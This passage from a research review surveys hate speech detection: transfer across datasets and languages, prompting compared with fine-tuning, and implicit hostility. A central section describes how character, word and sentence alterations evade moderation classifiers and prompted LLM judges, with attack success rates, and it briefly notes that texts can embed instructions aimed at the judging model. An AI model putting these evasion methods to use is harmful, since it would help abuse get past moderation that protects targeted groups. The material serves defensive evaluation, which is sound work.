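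| EDOS-A, sexism | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| HASOC19-A, hateful or offensive posts | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| HatEval19-A, hate against immigrants and women | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 |
| OffensEval20-A, offensive tweets | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 |

On these tasks, full training added 10.8 points and training on the other datasets added 5.8, about half as much. This share varied widely by task. On misogyny, training on the other datasets gave 88% of the gain from full training, probably because EDOS and other datasets also label sexism, but on HASOC19-A and HatEval19-A it gave none of the gain.

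GPT-5-mini averaged 74.6 with a prompt alone, slightly more than the left-out models' 73.2. Over all 17 tasks it averaged 55.3, slightly less than their 56.4. Training on dozens of other datasets made a small model about as accurate on a new dataset as a much stronger model given only a prompt. That could save a platform a lot of money, but it doesn't show that such training improves accuracy on new datasets more than choosing a stronger model does. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 may also have seen some of these public datasets in training.

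The zero-shot scores are probably lower than they could be. Edman and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompts, which contained no definitions or annotation guidelines. They report that none of their few-shot prompts performed as well as the zero-shot one. A better prompt would raise the zero-shot baseline and reduce the apparent benefit of training.

When a developer has labels for the target dataset, adding the other 35 datasets to the training data helps only a little. HIPPO beat models trained on a single dataset in 14 of 17 tasks, but its average score was just 2.3 points higher. The biggest gain, from 64.3 to 73.4, was on AMI18's categories of misogyny, some of which closely resemble categories in EDOS.

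### Where training on other datasets made things worse

On six of the 17 tasks, the models trained without the test dataset did worse than the untrained Qwen3:

| Task | Zero-shot | Test dataset left out | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval19-A, hate speech | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| HatEval19-B, two tasks, including whether hate is targeted | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| HASOC19-A, hateful or offensive posts | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
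| HASOC19-C, whether abuse is targeted | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| OffensEval20-B, whether abuse is targeted | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| ParaDetox, polite rewriting | 48.0 | 46.4 | 64.8 |

Edman and colleagues point out that three of these involve deciding whether abuse has a target. They suspect that the datasets differ in their guidelines or in how researchers collected the texts. In HatEval19's training data, 51% of the texts are targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. HatEval19 also defines "targeted" more narrowly. A model trained on the other two datasets would therefore label far too many HatEval19 texts as targeted.

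This explanation works less well for HASOC19 and OffensEval20, whose proportions are similar. Their scores stayed below the zero-shot level even after training on all 36 datasets, so leaving out the test data can't fully explain the low scores. Training on lopsided labels may have biased the models towards the more common label. If 85% of test texts were targeted, labelling every text as targeted would give a macro-F1 of about 46, close to the 44.0 on HASOC19-C from the model trained without the test data.

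On HatEval19-A, training only on HatEval19's own texts gave a score of 55.7, less than the untrained model's 58.1 and much less than GPT-5-mini's 66.8. The training and test texts probably differ in some important way. If so, a detector can be tested on a new distribution even within one dataset.

### Does a new language cost more than a new dataset?

A detector that moves to another language usually moves to another dataset too, so a lower score could come from either change. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a set of English tweets, and tested it on a second dataset, MLMA, which has English, French and Arabic parts. They defined

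dataset effect = score on OLID − score on English MLMA

language effect = score on English MLMA − score on French or Arabic MLMA

Ren and colleagues found that changing the dataset lowered detectors' scores much more than changing the language did. As a hypothetical example, a detector that scored 80 on OLID, 55 on English MLMA and 50 on French MLMA would have lost 25 points from the change of dataset and 5 from the change of language.

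The subtraction is valid only if the three parts of MLMA are equally hard apart from their language, and they are not. Only 11.8% of the English test texts are inoffensive, compared with 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic. Macro-F1 gives the rare class half the weight, and a few mistakes can sharply lower that class's score, so the English part may be unusually hard. That would exaggerate the effect of changing dataset and understate the effect of changing language. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance mattered more than how closely the languages were related.

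Continuing to train the English classifier on up to 500 MLMA texts improved its MLMA scores, but lowered its OLID scores four to nine times as much as training on both datasets together did. Joint training lowered OLID scores by 3.2 to 4.1 points and raised MLMA scores by 8.1 to 42.6 points. A platform that adds a language should therefore include some of the old training data when it retrains, and retest the languages it already covers.

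### Training in one language and testing in another

Extensive training on English can make a detector worse in other languages. Edman and colleagues tested HIPPO, which had such training, on text in other languages while keeping the prompt in English. It did worse than Qwen3 without that training on both ordinary datasets and translated versions of HateCheck, with the largest drops in Arabic and Hindi. HIPPO classified harmless HateCheck cases almost perfectly in every language but did poorly on slurs, which differ from one language to another.

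Edman and colleagues suggest that the model was more familiar with harmless text from its original training. Another possibility is that English training made it less likely to answer "yes" when a post had no words it recognised as hateful. Such a detector would score well on harmless posts without understanding them, and lowering its threshold might catch some of the hateful posts it missed.

Training on less English data avoided most of the damage. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset was about as good as the zero-shot model on ordinary datasets in other languages and generally better on HateCheck. So more English training is not always better for a developer whose users write in several languages.

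English may also be the wrong language to train on for detecting hate speech in other languages. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on hate speech data in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. They used up to about 9,000 training posts per language, and in most languages about half were hateful. The English version had a macro-F1 of 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, while the versions trained on those languages scored between 90 and 94 on their own language. Some pairs of distant languages did worse than guessing, which would score about 50. The version trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic and 42 on Spanish.

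Transfer between other languages could be as good as training on the target language. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, and Bokaei and colleagues report that Urdu models often beat those trained on Hindi or Bengali. Linguistic similarity was the best predictor of transfer they measured, but its correlation with the scores was only 0.46. A model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, an unrelated language.

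The datasets probably explain some of these patterns. All the English, French, Spanish and German posts came from the same collection, so shared labelling practices may have helped transfer between them. The Urdu data contains many slurs and explicit religious attacks, which are easier to recognise in another language. The researchers read individual examples and found that open abuse transferred best. For instance, a model trained on Persian recognised a racist death wish in French, but one trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post that used a historical reference to disparage women.

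Compared with training on a single language, training on all 14 together lowered scores by 16 points each for Persian and Malay, 13 for Bengali and 12 for Hindi, while raising them by 2 to 5 points for the European languages. Taking 2,000 posts from each language reduced the losses, but Persian still lost 13 points and Malay 15. Training on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another worked better, raising scores by about 3 points on average and lowering none. This gain may be slightly overstated, because Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups using results on the same test sets.

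### Prompts compared with local training data

A developer with labelled posts in the target language can train on them instead of relying on transfer. In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) compared this training with prompting in eight languages. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on each language's own dataset and tried many prompts on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The few-shot prompts contained up to five hateful and five harmless examples from the training data. The table gives macro-F1 for the better encoder and the best prompt, on real posts and on HateCheck.

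| Language | Hateful share of dataset | Real posts, fine-tuned | Real posts, prompted | HateCheck, fine-tuned | HateCheck, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 59.2 | 55.6 | 24.9 | 66.6 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| French | 11.0% | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 86.1 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 79.7 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 87.1 |
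| German | 42.4% | 80.4 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Turkish | – | 92.7 | 81.8 | – | – |

Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on real posts in five of the eight languages, but by a wide margin only in Spanish and Turkish. Both methods failed in French, where 11% of posts were hateful and labelling every post harmless would give a macro-F1 of 47.

The comparison favours prompting because, for each language, the table shows the prompt and model that scored highest on the test posts, whereas a developer would have to choose without knowing those scores. On Italian posts, Llama's zero-shot score ranged from 32.9 to 75.9 depending on the prompt, and the best wording varied between languages and models.

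Prompting beat the encoders on HateCheck in all seven languages that have a version of it. Ghorbanpour and colleagues take this as a sign that large language models generalise better, but the size of the gap probably depends heavily on the base rate. About 70% of HateCheck cases are hateful, so a detector that labelled every case non-hateful would have a macro-F1 of about 23. The encoders scored between 25 and 27 in Hindi, Arabic and French, the three languages whose training data had the fewest hateful posts, apparently because they had learned to label almost everything non-hateful. In the other four languages, they scored between 54 and 74. A different threshold might have helped, but this is hard to judge because the study doesn't report AUC.

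Ghorbanpour and colleagues also varied the number of training posts to see when one of the encoders overtook the best prompt. This took 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, even 2,000 posts were not enough. A developer starting in a new language could therefore begin with a prompt, label a few hundred posts to test it, and then use the same posts to find out whether training an encoder helps.

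Another option is to translate a post into English before judging it. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Urdu, cites earlier work in which translating first worked better than prompting in the original language for three South Asian languages. Ghorbanpour and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a prompt that asked the model to translate and then classify. But they limited every answer to ten tokens, which is too short for most translations, so the models had to answer without writing one. The same limit applied to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

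### Tests in Southeast Asian languages

Fine-tuning does not always hurt performance on functional tests. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a version of HateCheck for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models helped translate 655 sentence templates, native speakers corrected them, and local experts chose the groups and slurs to insert. Three native speakers then labelled each case in a large sample, and the researchers kept only cases that all three gave the intended label.

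They tested 12 prompted models on these cases and on an earlier suite in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. They also fine-tuned nine open-weight models on up to 5,000 social media posts from each dataset. The table shows the average F1 of the nine models before and after this training, and the score of OpenAI's o3 with a prompt alone.

| Language | Nine open-weight models, prompted | The same models, fine-tuned | o3, prompted |
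|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71.4 | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Tagalog | 63.7 | 71.3 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 70.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| Vietnamese | 76.3 | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| Malay | 69.5 | 70.2 | 85.9 |
| Mandarin | 68.5 | 63.1 | 83.3 |
| Singlish | 71.7 | 76.7 | 83.1 |
| Tamil | 66.1 | 72.4 | 86.0 |

These figures are better for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is. About 68% of the cases generated for the four new languages are hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 81 if the figures are F1 for the hateful class, which is higher than most of the models, or about 40 if they are macro-F1.

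Fine-tuning raised the average in six of the eight languages, whereas the encoders in the previous study did far worse than prompted models on HateCheck. The models here were larger, and most of the training sets had equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. The average fell in Indonesian, which had the least balanced training set, with only 29% of posts hateful. This fits the idea that the encoders did poorly largely because of the proportions of hateful and harmless posts in their training data.

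The balance of the training data can't explain the drop in Mandarin, where the training set was evenly split and the average still fell by more than 5 points. Gemma, the best open-weight model in Mandarin before training, lost 12 points. Ng and colleagues point out that the Mandarin tests include disguised spellings that may be rare in the training posts. The posts also came from a dataset of offensive language, so its labels may not match the test suite's definition of hate speech.

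Using a stronger model helped more consistently than fine-tuning did. With only a prompt, o3 beat the average fine-tuned model by at least 5 points in every language. Gemma, the best fine-tuned open-weight model, beat o3 only in Thai, Vietnamese and Singlish. o3 still scored 9 points lower in Thai than in Indonesian, and weaker models varied more between languages. Pangea, a multilingual model not originally trained on Tagalog, scored 53.8 in Tagalog and 73.9 in Vietnamese. Fine-tuning raised its Tagalog score by 14 points.

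Across languages, models recognised threats and slurs fairly reliably, but they often flagged posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it or that negated a hateful statement. Fine-tuning reduced errors on posts quoting hate speech to condemn it in several languages, but many models still got more than half of these posts wrong.

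## Do detectors still work when toxic text is deliberately altered?

Random misspellings usually do little harm to a detector's performance, but alterations chosen because the detector misses them do much more. When researchers used programs to search for such alterations, they got at least 73% of flagged texts past each of three widely used classifiers. The published tests of prompted models covered here are easier to pass because they use alterations fixed in advance, but some models still lost more than 20 percentage points of sensitivity on text that people could read.

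### Random changes and selected ones

The learned prompt in the 2023 study flagged 98 of 100 toxic posts before random changes to their spelling and 97 afterwards. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports a broader test of trained classifiers on 3,000 tweets with random typing errors, abbreviations and slang. Slang made almost no difference, and heavy use of abbreviations lowered the baseline classifier's F1 by only 0.65 points, to 96.8. Inserting stray characters at the highest rate tested reduced F1 more, from about 97.5 to 81.2.

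These tests measure the average effect of a change, but a single version that works is enough to evade a filter. Suppose a random change has a 3% chance of getting a given post through. A test that alters each post once will find that the detector still catches 97%. But if someone tries 100 changes, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

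In practice the chances are not independent, because some posts are hard to disguise from a particular detector, and this lowers the figure. But a person who sees the detector's score after each attempt doesn't have to guess at random. A good result on random misspellings is therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand deliberate evasion.

Researchers alter texts at three levels. Character-level changes affect spelling, word-level changes replace words with others of similar meaning, and sentence-level changes reword the whole text. The usual measure is the attack success rate:

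attack success rate = flagged texts that pass after alteration / texts flagged before alteration

Texts that the detector missed from the start don't count. Like sensitivity, the rate says nothing about false alarms.

### Selected alterations against three classifiers

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this rate for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate, an open-source classifier trained on tweets. All three are dedicated classifiers, so the results don't apply directly to prompted models. The researchers sampled 120 hateful texts from a collection that six language models had written about 34 identity groups, using only texts that all three detectors had flagged. They then ran five automated methods, each of which kept altering a text until the detector no longer flagged it or the method ran out of options. The table covers the character-level method,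 the most effective word-level method and the sentence-level method, with ranges across the three detectors.

| What the method changed | Attack success rate | Successful alterations that stayed equally hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.73–0.78 | 76–88% |
| Words | 0.97–0.98 | 73–93% |
| Words, except those naming a group | 0.85–0.96 | 95–100% |
| The whole text | 0.82–0.94 | 35–44% |

The last column matters because a detector is right to pass a text that is no longer hateful. Three of the researchers checked samples of the altered texts to see whether they were still hateful and targeted the same group. Most of the failures in this check came from changes to the words that named the group. Rewording the whole text often removed the hate. Against OpenAI's endpoint, rewording had a success rate of 0.94, but only 44% of the results stayed equally hateful, so it produced a hateful text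 that passed in about 42% of cases. The word-level method that left group names alone produced one in about 92% of cases.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The programs received the detector's score after every attempt, and most methods needed more than 100 attempts per text. Public services such as Perspective also return scores, but a platform that only leaves a post up or removes it reveals much less, so its detector would probably be harder to evade.

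### What the replication changed

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a replication by Becker and colleagues, confirmed that the three detectors are easy to evade but found a problem with the original sample. Shen and colleagues had selected texts that scored above 0.055 on OpenAI's endpoint, but in the tests a text passed if it scored below a much higher threshold, apparently 0.37. A text scoring 0.20 would therefore have been selected as flagged and then passed unaltered. Six of the 120 texts passed this way. The sample also had too few texts from jailbroken models (models prompted to ignore their safety training), which produced 83% of the sample but 95% of the texts it was meant to represent.

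Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample of 120 texts from the same collection, using the same thresholds for selection and testing. Success rates were on average 0.062 lower than the original ones. The six texts probably don't explain a difference this large, although Becker and colleagues think they could. The original rates for OpenAI's endpoint are possible with 114 texts but not with 120, so Shen and colleagues seem to have left those six out of the calculation. The shortage of jailbroken texts and chance may both have contributed. With 120 texts, a success rate near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, and because every method used the same texts, an unusually easy sample would raise all the rates together.

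The replication also tested a newer version of OpenAI's moderation model. On the original sample, attack success rates against the newer model differed from those against the older one by about 0.05 on average, and most were lower. The largest drop, 0.13, was for word-level changes that left group names alone. These changes are also the most likely to preserve the hate, so the improvement is probably real.

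The newer model is still easy to evade. The least effective method, which changed only characters, succeeded on 71.1% of flagged texts in the original sample and 66.7% in the fairer one. Becker and colleagues judged 80% of its successful alterations to be as hateful as the originals. This implies that more than half of the flagged texts had an equally hateful version that evaded detection, although the researchers checked only about ten altered texts for each combination of method and detector.

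Both studies started from machine-written hate speech, and the detectors scored higher on it than on human-written text. In the original study, Perspective had an F1 of 0.821 on the machine-written texts and 0.679 on human comments from Measuring Hate Speech. In the replication, Perspective scored 0.819 and 0.484, and OpenAI's newer model scored 0.838 and 0.520. Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap, and so may the replication's thresholds, which were chosen to maximise F1, apparently on the machine-written texts. But if a detector misses many human posts that haven't been altered, the attack success rate doesn't count those misses.

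### Prompted models and disguised spelling

Most recent tests of prompted models use Chinese or Korean, whose writing systems offer many ways to change how a word looks without making it unreadable. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, disguised about 2,500 toxic Chinese sentences in eight ways, based on the look, sound, order or meaning of the characters. They changed 28% of the characters on average. Four native speakers rated the results 3.9 out of 5 for readability, and the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3.

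They gave nine models a definition of toxicity and asked for a decision. The table shows the sensitivity of four of them, averaged over the eight disguises, with the prompt in Chinese and in English:

| Model | Original text, Chinese prompt | Disguised text, Chinese prompt | Original text, English prompt | Disguised text, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 86% | 90% | 69% |
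| GPT-4o | 81% | 73% | 77% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 92% | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 60% | 71% | 44% |

Writing the prompt in Chinese raised GPT-4o's sensitivity by 28 points on disguised text, but by only 4 on the original text. Replacing characters with others that sound the same reduced o3-mini's sensitivity to 49%, while switching from simplified to traditional characters had no effect on it. GPT-4o flagged more toxic sentences in traditional characters than in the original simplified ones. The unusual script itself may have made GPT-4o more likely to flag a sentence, but Yang and colleagues disguised only toxic sentences, so their main test can't show whether disguise causes false alarms.

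In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) filled this gap by disguising both harmful and harmless texts. They tested 12 more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 980 Chinese texts. Their disguises split characters into parts or replaced some parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. In a separate check, two people correctly identified 99% of the altered characters without context.

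When texts were disguised, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and false alarms on texts that were harmless or too unclear to judge rose by 4.7 points. When the disguise covered both the key words and the rest of the text, misses rose by 12.5 points. These losses are smaller than those most models had in the earlier Chinese test, but the disguises were different, so the results don't show that newer models are more robust.

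Many individual decisions also changed, even though average accuracy fell by just 5 points. Choosing among four labels, the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions that had been right on the original text. Accuracy before any disguise was about 65% on a smaller, more tightly controlled set. If it was similar on the full set, about 16% of all decisions went from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. Disguise therefore made the models' decisions less predictable as well as slightly worse. The labels were also debatable, since the two annotators' initial agreement was low (kappa = 0.33).

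There is less evidence for English. In zero-shot tests on HateCheck, Melis and colleagues found that Mistral missed between 24% and 33% of hateful posts in four tests of altered spelling. Llama 3 missed no more than 8% in any test of altered spelling. But it wrongly flagged 94% of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, so it may have caught the disguised posts partly because it flagged so many posts overall.

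In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called KOTOX from 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences. They defined 17 rules based on how Korean speakers disguise text online, then applied the same two to four rules to both sentences in a pair. Small classifiers trained on this data performed nearly as well as, or better than, GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt.

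KOTOX also tests whether prompted models can read disguised text at all. Lee and colleagues asked them to restore disguised neutral sentences to standard Korean, and measured how closely the characters matched the original on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Who restored the text | Score |
|---|---|
| Three open-weight models, zero-shot | 8–15 |
| The same models, five examples | 14–21 |
| The same models, fine-tuned | 34–40 |
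| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, five examples | 53 |
| Three native speakers | 82 |

These scores probably understate how well the models would classify the same sentences, because a detector can recognise an insult without restoring the original text perfectly. Still, the gap between GPT-4.1 and native speakers is large enough that people can exchange messages the model can't interpret.

Prompted models have a further weakness, because a text can contain instructions addressed to the model that is judging it.

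### Restoring normal spelling

One defence is to undo the disguise before classifying the text. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) tested a simple version on Chinese posts disguised by sound, adding each post's pronunciation in Latin letters to the prompt alongside the original. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B did better with the added pronunciation than when told to reason step by step, and came close to the best reasoning models tested.

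This method suits one kind of disguise. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) also restores Chinese words disguised by sound, using a list of toxic terms and a map of characters that sound alike, but its main results exclude disguises that use emoji. A platform would have to add a method for each new kind of disguise or use a model that can handle many.

A general model's restoration errors can be hard to notice. Lee and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model rarely left disguised characters in its output. It wrote fluent Korean and invented words where it could not recover the original. If a restoration program turned a disguised insult into a harmless sentence, the detector would pass it. Running the detector on both the disguised text and the restored version would reduce this risk but cause more false alarms. Fine-tuned models also scored lower on 144 disguised reviews from real websites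 (22 to 31) than on KOTOX (34 to 40).

Warning a model that a text may be disguised helps very little. In the Chinese test by Wang and colleagues, a warning raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was disguised by only 1.0 point for split characters and 1.4 points for symbols from other scripts. Showing the text as an image improved results for the symbols but worsened them for split characters. Models made many errors even when they had correctly written out the intended message, though some of these errors probably reflect disagreement with the labels rather than the disguise.

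Restoring spelling can't help against word-level or sentence-level changes, because the altered text is already spelled normally. In the HateBench tests, word-level changes were the most effective against all three classifiers.

### Training on altered examples

Training on disguised text worked well in the Korean study. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on ordinary sentences had an F1 of 91.9 on ordinary text and 70.0 on disguised text. Training on KOTOX instead gave an F1 of 92.0 on ordinary text and 85.0 on disguised text. Another classifier improved even more, but its results varied so much between training runs that the size of the gain is uncertain.

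Yang and colleagues got a much worse outcome when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only 10 to 40 disguised Chinese examples. They looked at three kinds of disguise:

| GPT-4o-mini | Sensitivity on disguised text | Ordinary harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51–73% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples of the disguise in the prompt | 87–92% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 to 40 examples | 95–99% | 31–33% |

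If 2.7% of posts were toxic, a false-alarm rate of 31% would produce at least 11 false flags for every toxic post caught. Putting the examples in the prompt led to far fewer false alarms, but human reviewers found that the model had misinterpreted the disguised words in 30% to 73% of the flagged cases they checked, depending on the disguise.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the harmless examples. KOTOX contains a disguised neutral sentence for every disguised toxic one, so a classifier can't reduce its errors by treating disguise as a sign of toxicity. The Chinese dataset disguises only toxic sentences. A few dozen of them could easily make a model answer "toxic" more often, much as training on HateCheck made BERT more likely to flag text with spaced-out letters. KOTOX also has thousands of training sentences, which must have helped. A developer who trains on disguised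 insults should therefore include harmless posts with the same disguises and measure false alarms on both ordinary and disguised text.

Shen and colleagues recommend adversarial training, which means training on texts altered to fool the detector, but they did not test it. The Korean classifiers were trained and tested on text altered by the same 17 rules, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues searched again for weaknesses after training. Their results show that a detector can learn to recognize known disguises, but not that it would resist someone looking for a new one.

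*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) finds the components inside a trained classifier that make it vulnerable to altered text and suppresses them. How vulnerable the classifier was and how much suppression helped both varied substantially between demographic groups, so a platform using this method should check its effect on each group separately.

### Human review and watching for repeated attempts

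Becker and colleagues conclude that human moderation remains important. The reading tests support this, since people recovered disguised text far better than models did. But neither HateBench study tested human review as a defence. Moderators who review only what the detector flags will never see the disguised posts it missed, so a platform also needs user reports or regular checks on a random sample of posts that the detector passed. Shen and colleagues suggest assigning more moderators to posts about groups for which the detector is less accurate.

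Shen and colleagues also suggest monitoring for bursts of nearly identical texts, because most of the successful methods needed more than 100 attempts. This would make evasion slower and riskier, but attackers could get around it. Rewording a whole text took fewer than 20 attempts on average, although the result was often no longer hateful. An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and test alterations on the copy instead. In the original study, texts altered to fool such a copy got past the real detector between 21% and 50% of the time, with a single attempt each. Building the copy first requires sending the real detector many texts, and Shen and colleagues recommend concentrating the monitoring on that stage.

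## Do detectors recognise implied hostility and spare harmless posts?

Some hostile posts contain no insult, slur or disguised word, and some posts that contain slurs are harmless. Recent prompted models do well on HateCheck's short sentences, and four scored above 95% in September 2026. They do much worse on subtler text. Even GPT-5-mini missed half of the vaguest hostile arguments in one test, and several older models agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs only slightly more often than chance.

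Making a detector more sensitive usually means that it misses less implied hostility but flags more harmless posts. Suppose a detector gives a toxicity score of 0.35 to a hostile, sarcastic post about a new mosque and 0.40 to a news report of an attack on a mosque. Any threshold low enough to flag the sarcastic post also flags the news report. Classifying both correctly requires a detector that is better at interpreting the posts or has more information about them.

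### Hostility without insults

Implicit hate is hostility towards a group that a writer expresses without slurs or open insults. It takes several forms:

| Form | Example | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "I'd lend her the van, but you know how women park." | The writer thinks women drive badly |
| Irony | "Wonderful, another mosque. Just what the town was missing." | The writer means the opposite |
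| Coded reference | "The people from over the bridge are buying houses again." | Which group lives over the bridge |
| Reasoned argument for exclusion | "The school is full, and refugee children need extra lessons. Local families should come first." | The writer wants to keep refugee children out |

Implicit hate can be more common than explicit hate. The Latent Hatred dataset, also called Latent Hate, contains 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About 33% are implicitly hateful and 5% are explicitly hateful (Brook and Markov, 2025, *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*).

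### Arguments that leave out their conclusion

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested detectors on arguments that lead readers towards a hostile conclusion without stating it. They built each argument backwards from an openly hateful post. With an invented example, the method works like this:

1. Extract the post's conclusion: "Refugees should be kept out of the swimming pool."
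2. Choose a general rule that could support it: "We should keep out anything that makes a place unsafe."
3. Find the premise that the rule needs: "Refugees make the pool unsafe."
4. Split the premise into a widely shared value and a factual-sounding claim: "Families deserve a safe pool. Complaints have doubled since the refugee hostel opened."
5. Show the detector only the two sentences from step 4.

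A language model wrote several candidates at each stage. A program kept those in which each step supported the next and was easy to follow, and two toxicity classifiers removed text that looked openly hateful. Human annotators then checked what remained, leaving 4,745 arguments. Su and colleagues also made two vaguer versions of each argument. One replaces the group's name with a coded phrase, such as "the hostel crowd", and the other turns the argument into a casual post with a disclaimer, such as "I've nothing against anyone, but it's odd when the complaints started."

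The table shows the percentage of texts that detectors flagged as hateful:

| Detector | Original post | Argument | Coded group | Veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Average of six prompted models | 89.8 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
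| Average of three guard models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| Average of three trained classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The selection of texts makes these drops look larger. An original post entered the benchmark only if more than seven of 11 detectors flagged it, and about half of the tested systems were among those 11. The arguments were included only if neither of two classifiers flagged them. Human readers also had trouble seeing some of the hostility. In a sample of 500 cases, they could infer a hostile view from 85% of the arguments, 76% of the versions with a coded group and 64% of those with veiled hostility. A detector that matched these readers would score about 64% in the last column. GPT-5-mini was 14 points below that, and the average detector was 43 points below.

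A missed argument is not always a moderation mistake. A resident could write the two sentences about the swimming pool to report a real problem, and many platforms would allow them. The scores measure whether a detector flags text written to support a hostile conclusion, not whether the text breaks a platform's rules. Disagreement about rules may also explain why GPT-5-mini flagged 85% of the arguments against gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those against elites, a group that most definitions of hate speech don't protect.

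Su and colleagues also built harmless arguments by reversing the conclusion, so that refugees, for example, should be welcome at the pool. On a mixture of hostile and harmless arguments, GPT-5-mini was 72.6% accurate, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and gpt-oss-20b 55.1%. These figures fit a test in which half the texts were harmless and the rest came from the veiled version. If so, GPT-5-mini's specificity follows from

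(0.498 + specificity) / 2 = 0.726

and is about 95%. The same calculation gives at least 99% for the other two models. Almost all their errors were therefore misses, and a lower threshold might have helped. But an argument for welcoming refugees is easy to recognise as harmless. A neutral report about complaints at the pool would be a harder test of specificity.

When the researchers added the missing premise from step 3 to the prompt, the share of veiled posts that Qwen3 4B flagged rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a premise such as "Refugees make the pool unsafe" is openly hostile, and the model may have reacted to that sentence alone. Adding the same premise to harmless posts would have shown whether it did.

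The gap can be smaller in short constructed sentences. In one of the Southeast Asian languages that Ng and colleagues tested, o3 detected 88% of implicitly derogatory cases and 98% of dehumanising ones. DeepSeek's model detected 38% and 79%, respectively.

### Sorting posts by what the detector needs to know

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, argue that one method can't suit every form of implicit hate, because the forms require different information. In their framework, a small BERT model first sorts each comment into one of three categories, and each category has its own method:

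- **Shallow** comments have a meaning that is clear from their wording. Another small BERT model classifies them by filling in a blank in a fixed template.
- **Targeted** comments refer to a person, place or event that the reader has to identify, such as "the people from over the bridge". A large language model explains the reference without judging the comment, and a small trained classifier then processes the comment and explanation together.
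- **Context-dependent** comments could be hostile or harmless in different situations. "She'll feel at home in the kitchen" might be a sexist joke or a compliment to a chef. A large model infers the likely situation and then decides, following written strategies that it developed on ten labelled examples.

The framework therefore combines trained classifiers with prompted models. Wang and colleagues tested it on two English datasets, SBIC and LHd, and two Chinese ones, State_ToxiCN and ProsCons. They compared it with 11 other methods, including GPT-4 with five examples in the prompt, classifiers trained on 400 or 800 texts, and DuPL, a system in which a language model debates possible signs of hate. The "best rival" in each column is the other method with the highest score on that measure.

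| Dataset | Framework, accuracy | Best rival, accuracy | GPT-4, accuracy | Framework, F1 | Best rival, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
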